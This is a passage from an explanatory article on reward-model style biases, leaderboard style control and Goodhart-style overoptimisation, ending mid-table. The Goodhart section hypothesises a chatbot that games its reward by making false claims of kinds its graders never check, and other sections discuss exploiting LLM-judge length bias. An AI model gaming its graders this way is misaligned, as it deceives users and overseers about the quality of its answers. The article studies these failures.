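Other preferences varied by dataset. Jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped in LMArena, but in PRISM it hurt more than any other feature the researchers compared across datasets. PRISM's participants discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion with 21 language models. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question hurt a response by 14 points in HH-RLHF, while asserting a definite opinion hurt it by 8 points in PRISM. Developers often mix such datasets, which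 trains the reward model on contradictory preferences.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because correctness might dominate people's choices. Their figures therefore describe conversations in which style can influence the choice most. They also stress that the features only correlate with people's choices, and that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused anyone's choice.

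In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, though three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability and that the annotators were rejecting irrelevant advice. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to score responses lower for mentioning sustainability, even when it is relevant.

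Raters' explanations seldom mention style. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in the reasons HelpSteer2's annotators wrote. Words about facts appeared in 25.1% of them, words about directness in 14.2%, and words about tone in 3.6%. Keyword counts are crude, and people describe their own reasons badly. But the annotators may well have been trying to judge substance, and even if they were, the reward model could still learn a preference for style.

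### How a model learns style from raters who ignore it

Suppose raters choose between two responses purely on quality. Let q be the difference in quality between the responses and s the difference in style, for instance in the amount of formatting, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let c be the correlation between q and s, so a positive c means that better responses tend to have more of the style.

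The reward model sees s exactly, because formatting is easy to detect. It sees quality only through a blur:

x = q + noise, where the noise has variance v and is unrelated to q and s

The model predicts quality as a·x + b·s. The weights a and b that make the average squared error smallest leave an error that is uncorrelated with both x and s, since otherwise the model could improve by using more of one or the other. That gives two equations:

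1 = a(1 + v) + bc

c = ac + b

The second equation gives b = c(1 − a). Putting this into the first gives the two weights:

weight on substance: a = (1 − c²) / (1 + v − c²)

weight on style: b = vc / (1 + v − c²)

With c = 0.5 and v = 1, the weight on style is 0.5 / 1.75, or 0.29, and the weight on the noisy view of substance is 0.75 / 1.75, or 0.43. Style has two-thirds as much weight as substance, although no rater cared about it. The weights for other amounts of noise, again with c = 0.5, are as follows:

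| Noise in the view of substance (v) | Weight on substance | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Reward models give style more weight when substance is harder to judge. A model that measures quality perfectly gives style no weight, however strongly style and quality are correlated. In this example, style outweighs substance once v exceeds 1.5. The low hard accuracy in maths and code on RM-Bench fits this pattern.

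These numbers are only an illustration, because real reward models learn from choices and are not linear. But if the quantities are normally distributed, a linear model fitted to the choices has weights in the same ratio. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that many reward functions explain the same preferences, and that preference data alone may not distinguish a spurious feature from one that matters.

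Using style improves the prediction on pairs like those in the training data, but it causes errors when somebody changes the style without changing the quality, as in a counterfactual pair. In such a pair, q is zero, but the predicted quality still rises by 0.29 for every unit of added style.

Raters are in much the same position as the model. Someone who can't check a claim, or doesn't have time to, may reasonably rely on signs that usually accompany a good answer. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers may have trusted the authoritative responses for this reason, not because they enjoyed the tone. If so, they were relying on a correlation between tone and quality that the hidden instructions had broken. The dataset records the same choice in either case, so removing a rater's taste for confidence would not be enough unless the rater also had better information about the facts.

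### Do reward models exaggerate what the data contain?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the style preferences they had measured with counterfactual pairs. All four of their reward models were trained on the Skywork dataset, so they took 2,500 comparisons from it and checked which responses contained each feature. When only one response was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These rates don't establish that raters liked the features themselves, because some of the questions called for a list and the structured response may have been better in other ways.

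The researchers then compared how strongly the features correlated with people's choices and with reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models. They take this as a sign that reward models rely too heavily on style and turn small imbalances in the data into large ones.

On average, the people who judged these pairs slightly avoided features that the models favoured, and these opposite signs are good evidence of a mismatch. The derivation above shows how this can happen without any fault in training. If style accompanies quality in the data, a model will favour style even when two responses are equally good and people see no reason to prefer the one with more of it.

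The size of these correlations does not show whether the models exaggerate the preference in their training data, because the correlations use only which version scores higher, not by how much. Suppose a reward model had learned from the training data only that a structured response wins 65.5% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it would score every structured response 0.64 above its plain counterpart. It would then pick the structured version every time, even though it had reproduced the raters' preference exactly. The rise from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% for the models on rewritten pairs therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models amplified the preference. A fairer test would convert each score gap into a probability and compare it with the share of people who chose that version.

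The people who judged the rewritten pairs were also different from the raters who supplied Skywork's training labels. An average over five features also hides large differences between them, since people strongly favoured structure and avoided jargon.

The reward models' mild preference for longer answers remains unexplained. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same correlation with human choices in the training sample as on the rewritten pairs, where people picked the longer version only a third of the time, so the sample offers no obvious reason for the preference. It may be partly noise, or it may come from comparisons outside the sample, from a combination of features, or from the language models on which the reward models were built.

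### Machine-written responses and labels

A reward model can learn only from differences between the responses in each pair of its preference dataset. If both responses to every prompt are bulleted lists, the model can't learn from them whether raters prefer lists. The method of generating responses therefore determines which styles the model can learn to favor. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in topic and less in style.

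Many older tests paired a strong language model with a weak one. The better answer in such a pair is usually also the more polished one, which is another source of the correlation that the derivation requires.

Labels from an LLM judge add the judge's own preferences. The LLM judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests chose the flattering response far more often than people did, and a reward model trained on such choices could learn to favour flattery more than the human raters did. The judge's instructions also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values from a list of 3,602 that might lead a judge to reward agreement, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher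 when the values were emphasised than when they were suppressed. The effect is modest given that the values were chosen to produce one, and values chosen at random moved the rate in both directions.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) studied one reward model from the OpenAssistant project before and after it was trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the dataset's texts for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the reward. Before this training, an eloquent text scored 1.40 points higher than one that was otherwise similar on the labelled features, and afterwards it scored 0.81 points higher. The preference for eloquence therefore came from the base language model or from earlier training on web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and training on the human choices in HH-RLHF reduced it.

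After training, the reward model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo tended to disagree with people on the same pairs. It agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had done so both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous or noisy human labels. The two models may also share preferences that people lack. Under either explanation, replacing the human labels with GPT-4 Turbo's would probably raise the reward model's measured accuracy, so the increase would not show that the new labels were better.

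## If readers like a style, is it wrong to reward it?

People and reward models both usually pick a list over the same content in a plain sentence. Whether the list deserves its higher score depends on what the score is supposed to predict. It could be which response a reader picks at a glance, which one they would pick after checking both, or which one is correct and useful to them, whether or not they would pick it.

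Suppose someone with a flat battery asks two chatbots how to jump-start a car. One explains it in a paragraph, and the other gives the same steps as a numbered list. Most readers would pick the list at a glance. A reader standing beside the car might still pick it after checking that the instructions match, because the next step is easier to find in a list. In that case the list is also more useful, and it deserves the higher score under all three targets.

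Now suppose the list has two steps in the wrong order. A reader who doesn't know the right order will still pick it, so a reward model meant to predict choices made at a glance should score it higher. If the score is meant to predict what the reader would choose after checking, or which answer will start the car, the higher score is an error.

Even after checking an answer, readers may not prefer the most useful one. A longer answer about a car breakdown might add that the alternator could be faulty and needs testing. A reader in a hurry might confirm that this is true, still prefer the short answer, and break down again the next day. The longer answer should then score higher if the score measures usefulness, but lower if it predicts the reader's choice.

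In tests on real responses, length helped to predict which response people would vote for, but not which was correct. Frick and colleagues included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that favours the longer response. On difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, it agreed with the voters 59.8% of the time, more often than five of the trained reward models did. On questions with checkable answers, it picked the correct response only 46% of the time on average, and 31% on one set of programming problems.

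### Separating style from ability on a leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) don't have to check the answers before they vote. Arena acknowledges that checking facts by hand is slow and that votes may not always reflect whether claims are correct. The site ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry formula, using a strength β for each chatbot instead of a score for each response.

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, added four terms for style:

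P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z's measure the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold text. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference by the sum, (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), and then rescales the result. Before rescaling, 20 extra tokens count for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. The regression estimates the γ's and β's together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the β's.

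| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the rescaling gives each difference a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes between equally strong chatbots, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins about 51%.

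The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so without a length term the list coefficient reflects part of the effect of length. The length coefficient could also reflect the effect of something the regression leaves out, such as completeness.

These formatting effects look small beside the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found on the same site. Perhaps this is because their study left out questions with objectively correct answers, where layout may matter less. LMSYS's regression also estimates a strength for each chatbot. If a chatbot formats nearly all its answers the same way, much of the effect of its formatting can be counted as part of its strength and stay in the ranking.

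The controls still changed several chatbots' ranks by a lot. The table gives their overall ranks, and the last column gives their ranks on difficult prompts.

| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four | Difficult prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
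| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, but the model gained only one place on difficult prompts and none overall. Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini further than controlling for length alone did, although length has the larger coefficient. A chatbot's rank depends both on how much its style differs from its rivals' and on how much voters respond to that style.

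### The same correction for an LLM judge

LMSYS borrowed the idea from work on AlpacaEval, an older benchmark in which chatbots answer 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer. The designers at first didn't control for length because the judge's preference for longer answers was similar to that of people in their data. When developers began competing on the leaderboard, it became clear that they could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

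Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how easy this was. When they told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own standard answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. Their correction fits this formula to the judge's choices:

P(chatbot beats baseline) = sigmoid(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · h_x)

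The first two terms are the strengths of the chatbot and the baseline. The length difference d is measured in standard deviations, and tanh flattens out, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The last term accounts for the difficulty h of each instruction x. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how the chatbot would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

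After the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking used here had no style control yet, so the correction brought the judge closer to voters who liked long answers themselves. This suggests that the judge had given length more weight than people did, but it doesn't show that length was worthless.

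The correction was also open to manipulation. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only strong ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the poor results to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% without length control to 25.9% with it. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that ordinary changes in requested length could still move one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. It argues that the right length is unclear for many questions, and recommends stating a length in the instruction so that keeping to it is part of answering correctly.

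### What does the correction remove?

Suppose one chatbot writes lists, another writes paragraphs, and the first wins 60% of the votes between them. That is a gap of about 0.41 in strength. Suppose also that the style terms account for the whole gap, so the controlled ranking puts the two level. At least three explanations fit the votes:

- The lists made the steps easier to follow. Style was then part of how quality reached the reader, and the control has removed real value.
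- The lists looked better but helped nobody. The control is then right.
- The first chatbot used lists when it had more to say, and voters responded to the extra content. The control has then removed credit for substance.

All three could produce the same votes and the same coefficients, so more votes of this kind would not help to choose between them. LMSYS acknowledges that length may correlate with quality that the regression doesn't measure. In its example, explaining the reasoning behind an answer might make the answer both longer and better. The same kind of correlation lets a reward model learn a preference for style from raters who ignore style.

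Researchers can't determine from the data alone what to control for. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator", meaning that the choice of chatbot affects the judge's verdict through length when it shouldn't. They use a regression to estimate the size of this effect, but that it is undesirable is their own judgment.

Counterfactual pairs can settle part of the question, because both versions have the same content, so extra content can't explain the votes. But we still can't tell from a vote whether the list helped or merely looked good. For the jump-start instructions, researchers would have to measure something else, such as how often readers connect the cables correctly. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but these wouldn't resolve the ambiguity if votes were the only outcome measured.

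Sometimes users ask for a particular style. Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones. Very negative answers won 54% against neutral ones, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. A harsh tone is part of a good answer to that request, and a general correction for tone would penalise the chatbot that followed it.

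Other influences on votes are easier to judge. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary conversation with one chatbot. These votes favored the answer on the left and chatbots from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each advantage. Being on the left can't make an answer better, so Arena loses nothing of value by removing that advantage.

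Arena uses style control on some leaderboards but not others. In August 2025 it returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking because style had different effects in search, and said it would study those effects. The style-controlled text ranking was still in use in 2026, when Hugging Face user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the public copy was missing a new Gemini model.

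In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factuality. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a factual claim as one that credible sources on the internet show to be true. Measuring correctness directly avoids guessing why voters like lists. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give factuality, and a true answer can be hard to follow or miss the point. Two weeks later, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced another ranking, this one based on reward models trained on millions of the site's votes, so it again scores models by what voters prefer.

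### Choosing the version that voters like

In April 2025 Meta released a language model called Llama 4 Maverick, but its high score on Chatbot Arena came from a different version. The site said Meta should have made clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to test the public version, and changed its policies. The customised version fell in the ranking when Arena controlled for formatting, tone and emojis, so its lively style may have accounted for part of its score.

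Customising a model to win votes is ordinary optimisation if the target is what people choose at a glance. But people read the leaderboard to learn about models they can use, and this score came from a different model.

A developer can also gain by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Chatbot Arena let selected companies test versions privately without publishing every result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about two million battles and found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before the Llama 4 release. Google had 10 between January and March 2025.

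Because each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, the highest of several scores is on average too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a developer who published only the higher score would gain from it. With the same margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

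Versions of a model usually differ, which increases the gain. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, for example, scored 1097 and 1059. The paper's simulation also allows for real differences, but the size of the simulated gain is uncertain because the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The part of the gain that comes from real differences needn't be luck, since voters may really prefer the chosen version. The score then measures votes accurately but may exaggerate any improvement in correctness.

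In another experiment, they trained a model on data mixtures with increasing amounts from Chatbot Arena, then tested it on Arena-Hard, which uses 500 prompts from the site and an LLM judge. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The researchers regard this as evidence that companies can fit their models to the leaderboard without improving them generally. Large companies also received much more of the Arena data, with Google and OpenAI together getting an estimated 39.6%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, as they acknowledge in the paper.

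Willison notes that the site's users enjoy trying unreleased models. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but want a public limit, for example three versions at a time, and publication of every score. The site's later policy (LMArena, 2025) restricts the leaderboard to generally available models. The site also stresses that its ranking code and part of its data are public, so outsiders can audit the results. In September 2025, it began labelling scores "preliminary" for models tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes had come in. New votes will gradually correct a lucky score, but not the advantage of a style that voters continue to prefer.

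### LLM judges and tests with known answers

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared an LLM judge's verdicts with tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used the automated version of Arena-Hard and asked the judge to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall verdict was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. These figures don't show that style determined the verdict, because the same judge gave all the ratings and may have rated style higher in answers it had already judged better for other reasons.

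The researchers got more direct evidence by changing the answers of the highest-scoring model and having a judge score them again.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

One false statement is a smaller edit than a whole answer rewritten in an irritating tone. Readers would probably dislike the sarcastic answers too, and compression may have removed useful explanation, even though the instructions were to keep every factual claim. But the false statements were important, such as saying that a condition never holds when it always does. If the score is meant to reflect what is correct and useful, 13% is a small penalty for errors like these.

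Feuer and colleagues also combined 19 existing tests with known answers into SOS-Bench and used it to evaluate three small Llama 3 models before and after DPO. Each model had already been trained on a different dataset to follow instructions.

| First training dataset | LLM judge | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
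| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's scores rose for all three models while their knowledge scores fell slightly. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that LLM judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, but its comparison of eight leading models is less clear-cut. Arena-Hard's correlations with two collections of tests with known answers were 0.40 and 0.51, and those for Chatbot Arena's human votes were 0.68 and 0.65. With only eight models, none of these four correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero, but that doesn't establish that there is no relation.

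A knowledge test doesn't measure how clear an explanation is, so some of the rise in the judge's scores may reflect answers that were easier to use. But a developer who looked only at the judge's scores would have seen the Magpie model's score more than double and missed its loss of knowledge.

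## What happens when a chatbot is optimised against the score?

Researchers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of responses. Optimisation shifts a chatbot towards the responses that score highest, and the reward model is more likely to overrate these than the responses in the test set. A reward model can therefore do well on the test and still make a chatbot's answers worse.

Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

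Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the scores. If a chatbot drafts 50 condolence letters and the reward model scores each a little too high or too low, the letter with the top score is probably one whose score is too high.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes responses outside the range in which the score was reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. A reward model trained on answers of up to 300 words, where longer ones were better, may give its highest score to a 3,000-word answer that people don't want to read. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

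Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to reward length. A chatbot can then raise its score by padding a 100-word answer to 200 words, still an ordinary length, without adding information.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the score on purpose. Dubois and colleagues did this when they tampered with GPT-4's answers to exploit AlpacaEval's length correction. A chatbot would be gaming the score if it worked out which kinds of claims its graders never check and made false claims of those kinds. Gao and colleagues thought the models they tested were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

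### Choosing the best of 64 responses

The regressional kind is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a response's score is its quality plus a style term, both independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A chatbot writes 64 responses, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

The largest of 64 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.34, so a developer who could select on quality directly would gain 2.34. The score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner's score averages 2.34 × 1.41, or 3.31. Only part of that is quality:

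expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(style))

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's quality averages 1.66. The score overstates the improvement by a factor of two, and the average quality is about 0.7 lower than if the developer had selected on quality. Selecting on the score still improves quality, and drawing more responses improves it further, but it would take about 1,300 responses to raise the average to 2.34.

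*Embedded Agency (2019)* describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest kind to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount the score. In this example, the developer should halve it. But halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the developer predicts quality more accurately but still chooses the same response.

This imaginary reward model scores the better response higher in 75% of random pairs, which is about as often as Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted their contractors' choices.

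### When the style term has a heavy tail

Now suppose extreme style terms are more common. Let the probability that the style term exceeds s be 1/s² for any s above 1. Three-quarters of responses have a style term between 1 and 2, but one in 100 has a term above 10, and one in 10,000 has a term above 100. Quality has the same distribution as before and is still independent of style.

On random pairs, this score agrees with quality about 80% of the time, so it would do better in an ordinary test than the first one. The average quality of the winning response is very different, however:

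| Responses drawn | Normal style term | Heavy-tailed style term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.03 |

Among 10,000 responses, the largest style term is typically about 120 and the second largest about 77. Quality rarely exceeds 4, so it can't make up the difference. The response with the largest style term nearly always gets the highest score, and its quality is no better than average because style and quality are independent. Among 64 responses, the two largest style terms are typically about 10 and 6, so an unusually good response still sometimes gets the highest score.

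Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the reward as true utility plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They assume that the error is independent of utility and meets a slightly stronger version of this condition, and that utility has a sufficiently lighter tail. If a developer then keeps only responses that score above a threshold, the average utility of those responses falls back to the average for all responses as the threshold rises.

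A KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, does not prevent this. Suppose one in every 100,000 of a policy's responses scores about one million, and the policy otherwise behaves as before. Those rare responses add about 10 to its average score. If the scores have a heavy tail, such responses were not extremely unlikely to begin with, so making them this frequent adds little KL divergence. As the scores become more extreme and the responses rarer, the added divergence approaches zero while the gain in average score stays the same. Utility hardly changes, because nearly all the responses are the same as before. This second result requires utility to be light-tailed but does not require independence. It shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on how the training proceeds.

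Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of utility, weakening the penalty raises utility without limit, provided utility itself has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly finds that the result depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm.

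Independence is a demanding assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give an example where it fails. Quality is standard normal. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality receive an error with standard deviation 2, and all others receive none. The score is unbiased at every level of quality and has no heavy tail. But only about one draw in a billion has quality above 6, while about one in 800 is a response of ordinary quality that scores above 6. Very high scores therefore come almost entirely from ordinary responses.

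The researchers tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. On random strings of tokens, the OpenAssistant model's scores also looked normal, but Starling's were ambiguous.

They also used a search algorithm to look for text with the highest possible Starling score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score, at a KL divergence of about 13, compared with about 3.2 for best-of-64. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so more extreme scores may exist, but there is no sign in these tests that heavy tails are a problem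 for these two models.

### An experiment with a gold reward model

Researchers need a separate measure of true quality to see whether responses get worse as the score rises. Asking people is expensive because each measurement takes many judgments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the people with a second reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the true quality and called it the gold reward model.

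The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the policy's gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, these formulas fitted the gold score:

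best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Each method has its own fitted values of α and β, and β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The α term describes the initial gain, and the β term describes the loss that eventually exceeds it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

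With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt and reaching zero again takes about 200 billion. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts where the previous one ended and can move the policy much further away. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much the two methods optimise.

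The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, and the researchers acknowledge that it probably fails there.

The kind of noise in the best-of-64 example can't explain the fall, because expected quality in that example always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy moves away from the text the proxy was trained on. They found that larger proxies had a smaller β, which they interpret as greater robustness. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a link between error and utility, because their own tests had found light tails, and light-tailed errors that were independent of utility would not have produced a fall. They also mention that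 OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

The other findings concerned what a developer can change:

- More comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly improved on chance.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.
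- A KL penalty worked like stopping early. At any given KL, policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score, though this result may depend on the training settings.

### What the gold model leaves out

This experiment measures overoptimisation only against the gold model's scores. If the gold model tends to score longer answers higher, padding that raises the score counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can differ from what people want, for instance when raters choose the option that only appears to do what they asked, and that their experiment doesn't capture this.

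The gold and proxy models also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have made similar mistakes. The researchers give correlation between reward models as one reason the results might not transfer to people. The proxy scores may have tracked the gold scores for longer than they would have tracked human judgment. The labels also had no noise, whereas human raters often disagree.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* extended the earlier results to DPO and related methods. The reinforcement learning formula again fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, so overoptimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. The main limitation remains, because the study used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, and these are also a proxy.

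Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their argument resembles the best-of-64 calculation. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses, so nobody can learn more from it than which of those responses is best. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, which limits the gain in quality. The KL divergence K sets a limit too, and the lower of the two applies:

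gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. The formula suggests that K should grow at the same rate as log(pM). If K grows more slowly, the developer gives up possible gains, and if it grows faster, the policy may exploit errors in the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a much larger gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, and one based on log M explained 99.0%. These fits are practically indistinguishable, but the √(log M) curve fitted significantly better for the larger proxies. Curves that rise with M or its square root fitted far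 worse. Returns to data therefore diminish sharply. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The rule also held approximately when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But the researchers only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model. They left training a policy by reinforcement learning, and testing with human preferences, to future work.

### How much of the gain was length?

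Researchers can also examine how the policy raised its score. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B models by reinforcement learning on three preference datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of long answers; Stack, with votes on technical answers; and RLCD, with automatically labelled conversations.

To separate length from other improvements, they grouped responses by length, in bands 20 tokens wide, and compared scores before and after training within each band. If training had raised scores only by making answers longer, scores within each band would not have risen. They also trained a second set of models on a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. A panel of simulated raters, built on OpenAI's models, compared both sets with the models before this training.

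| Dataset | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of score gain not explained by length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
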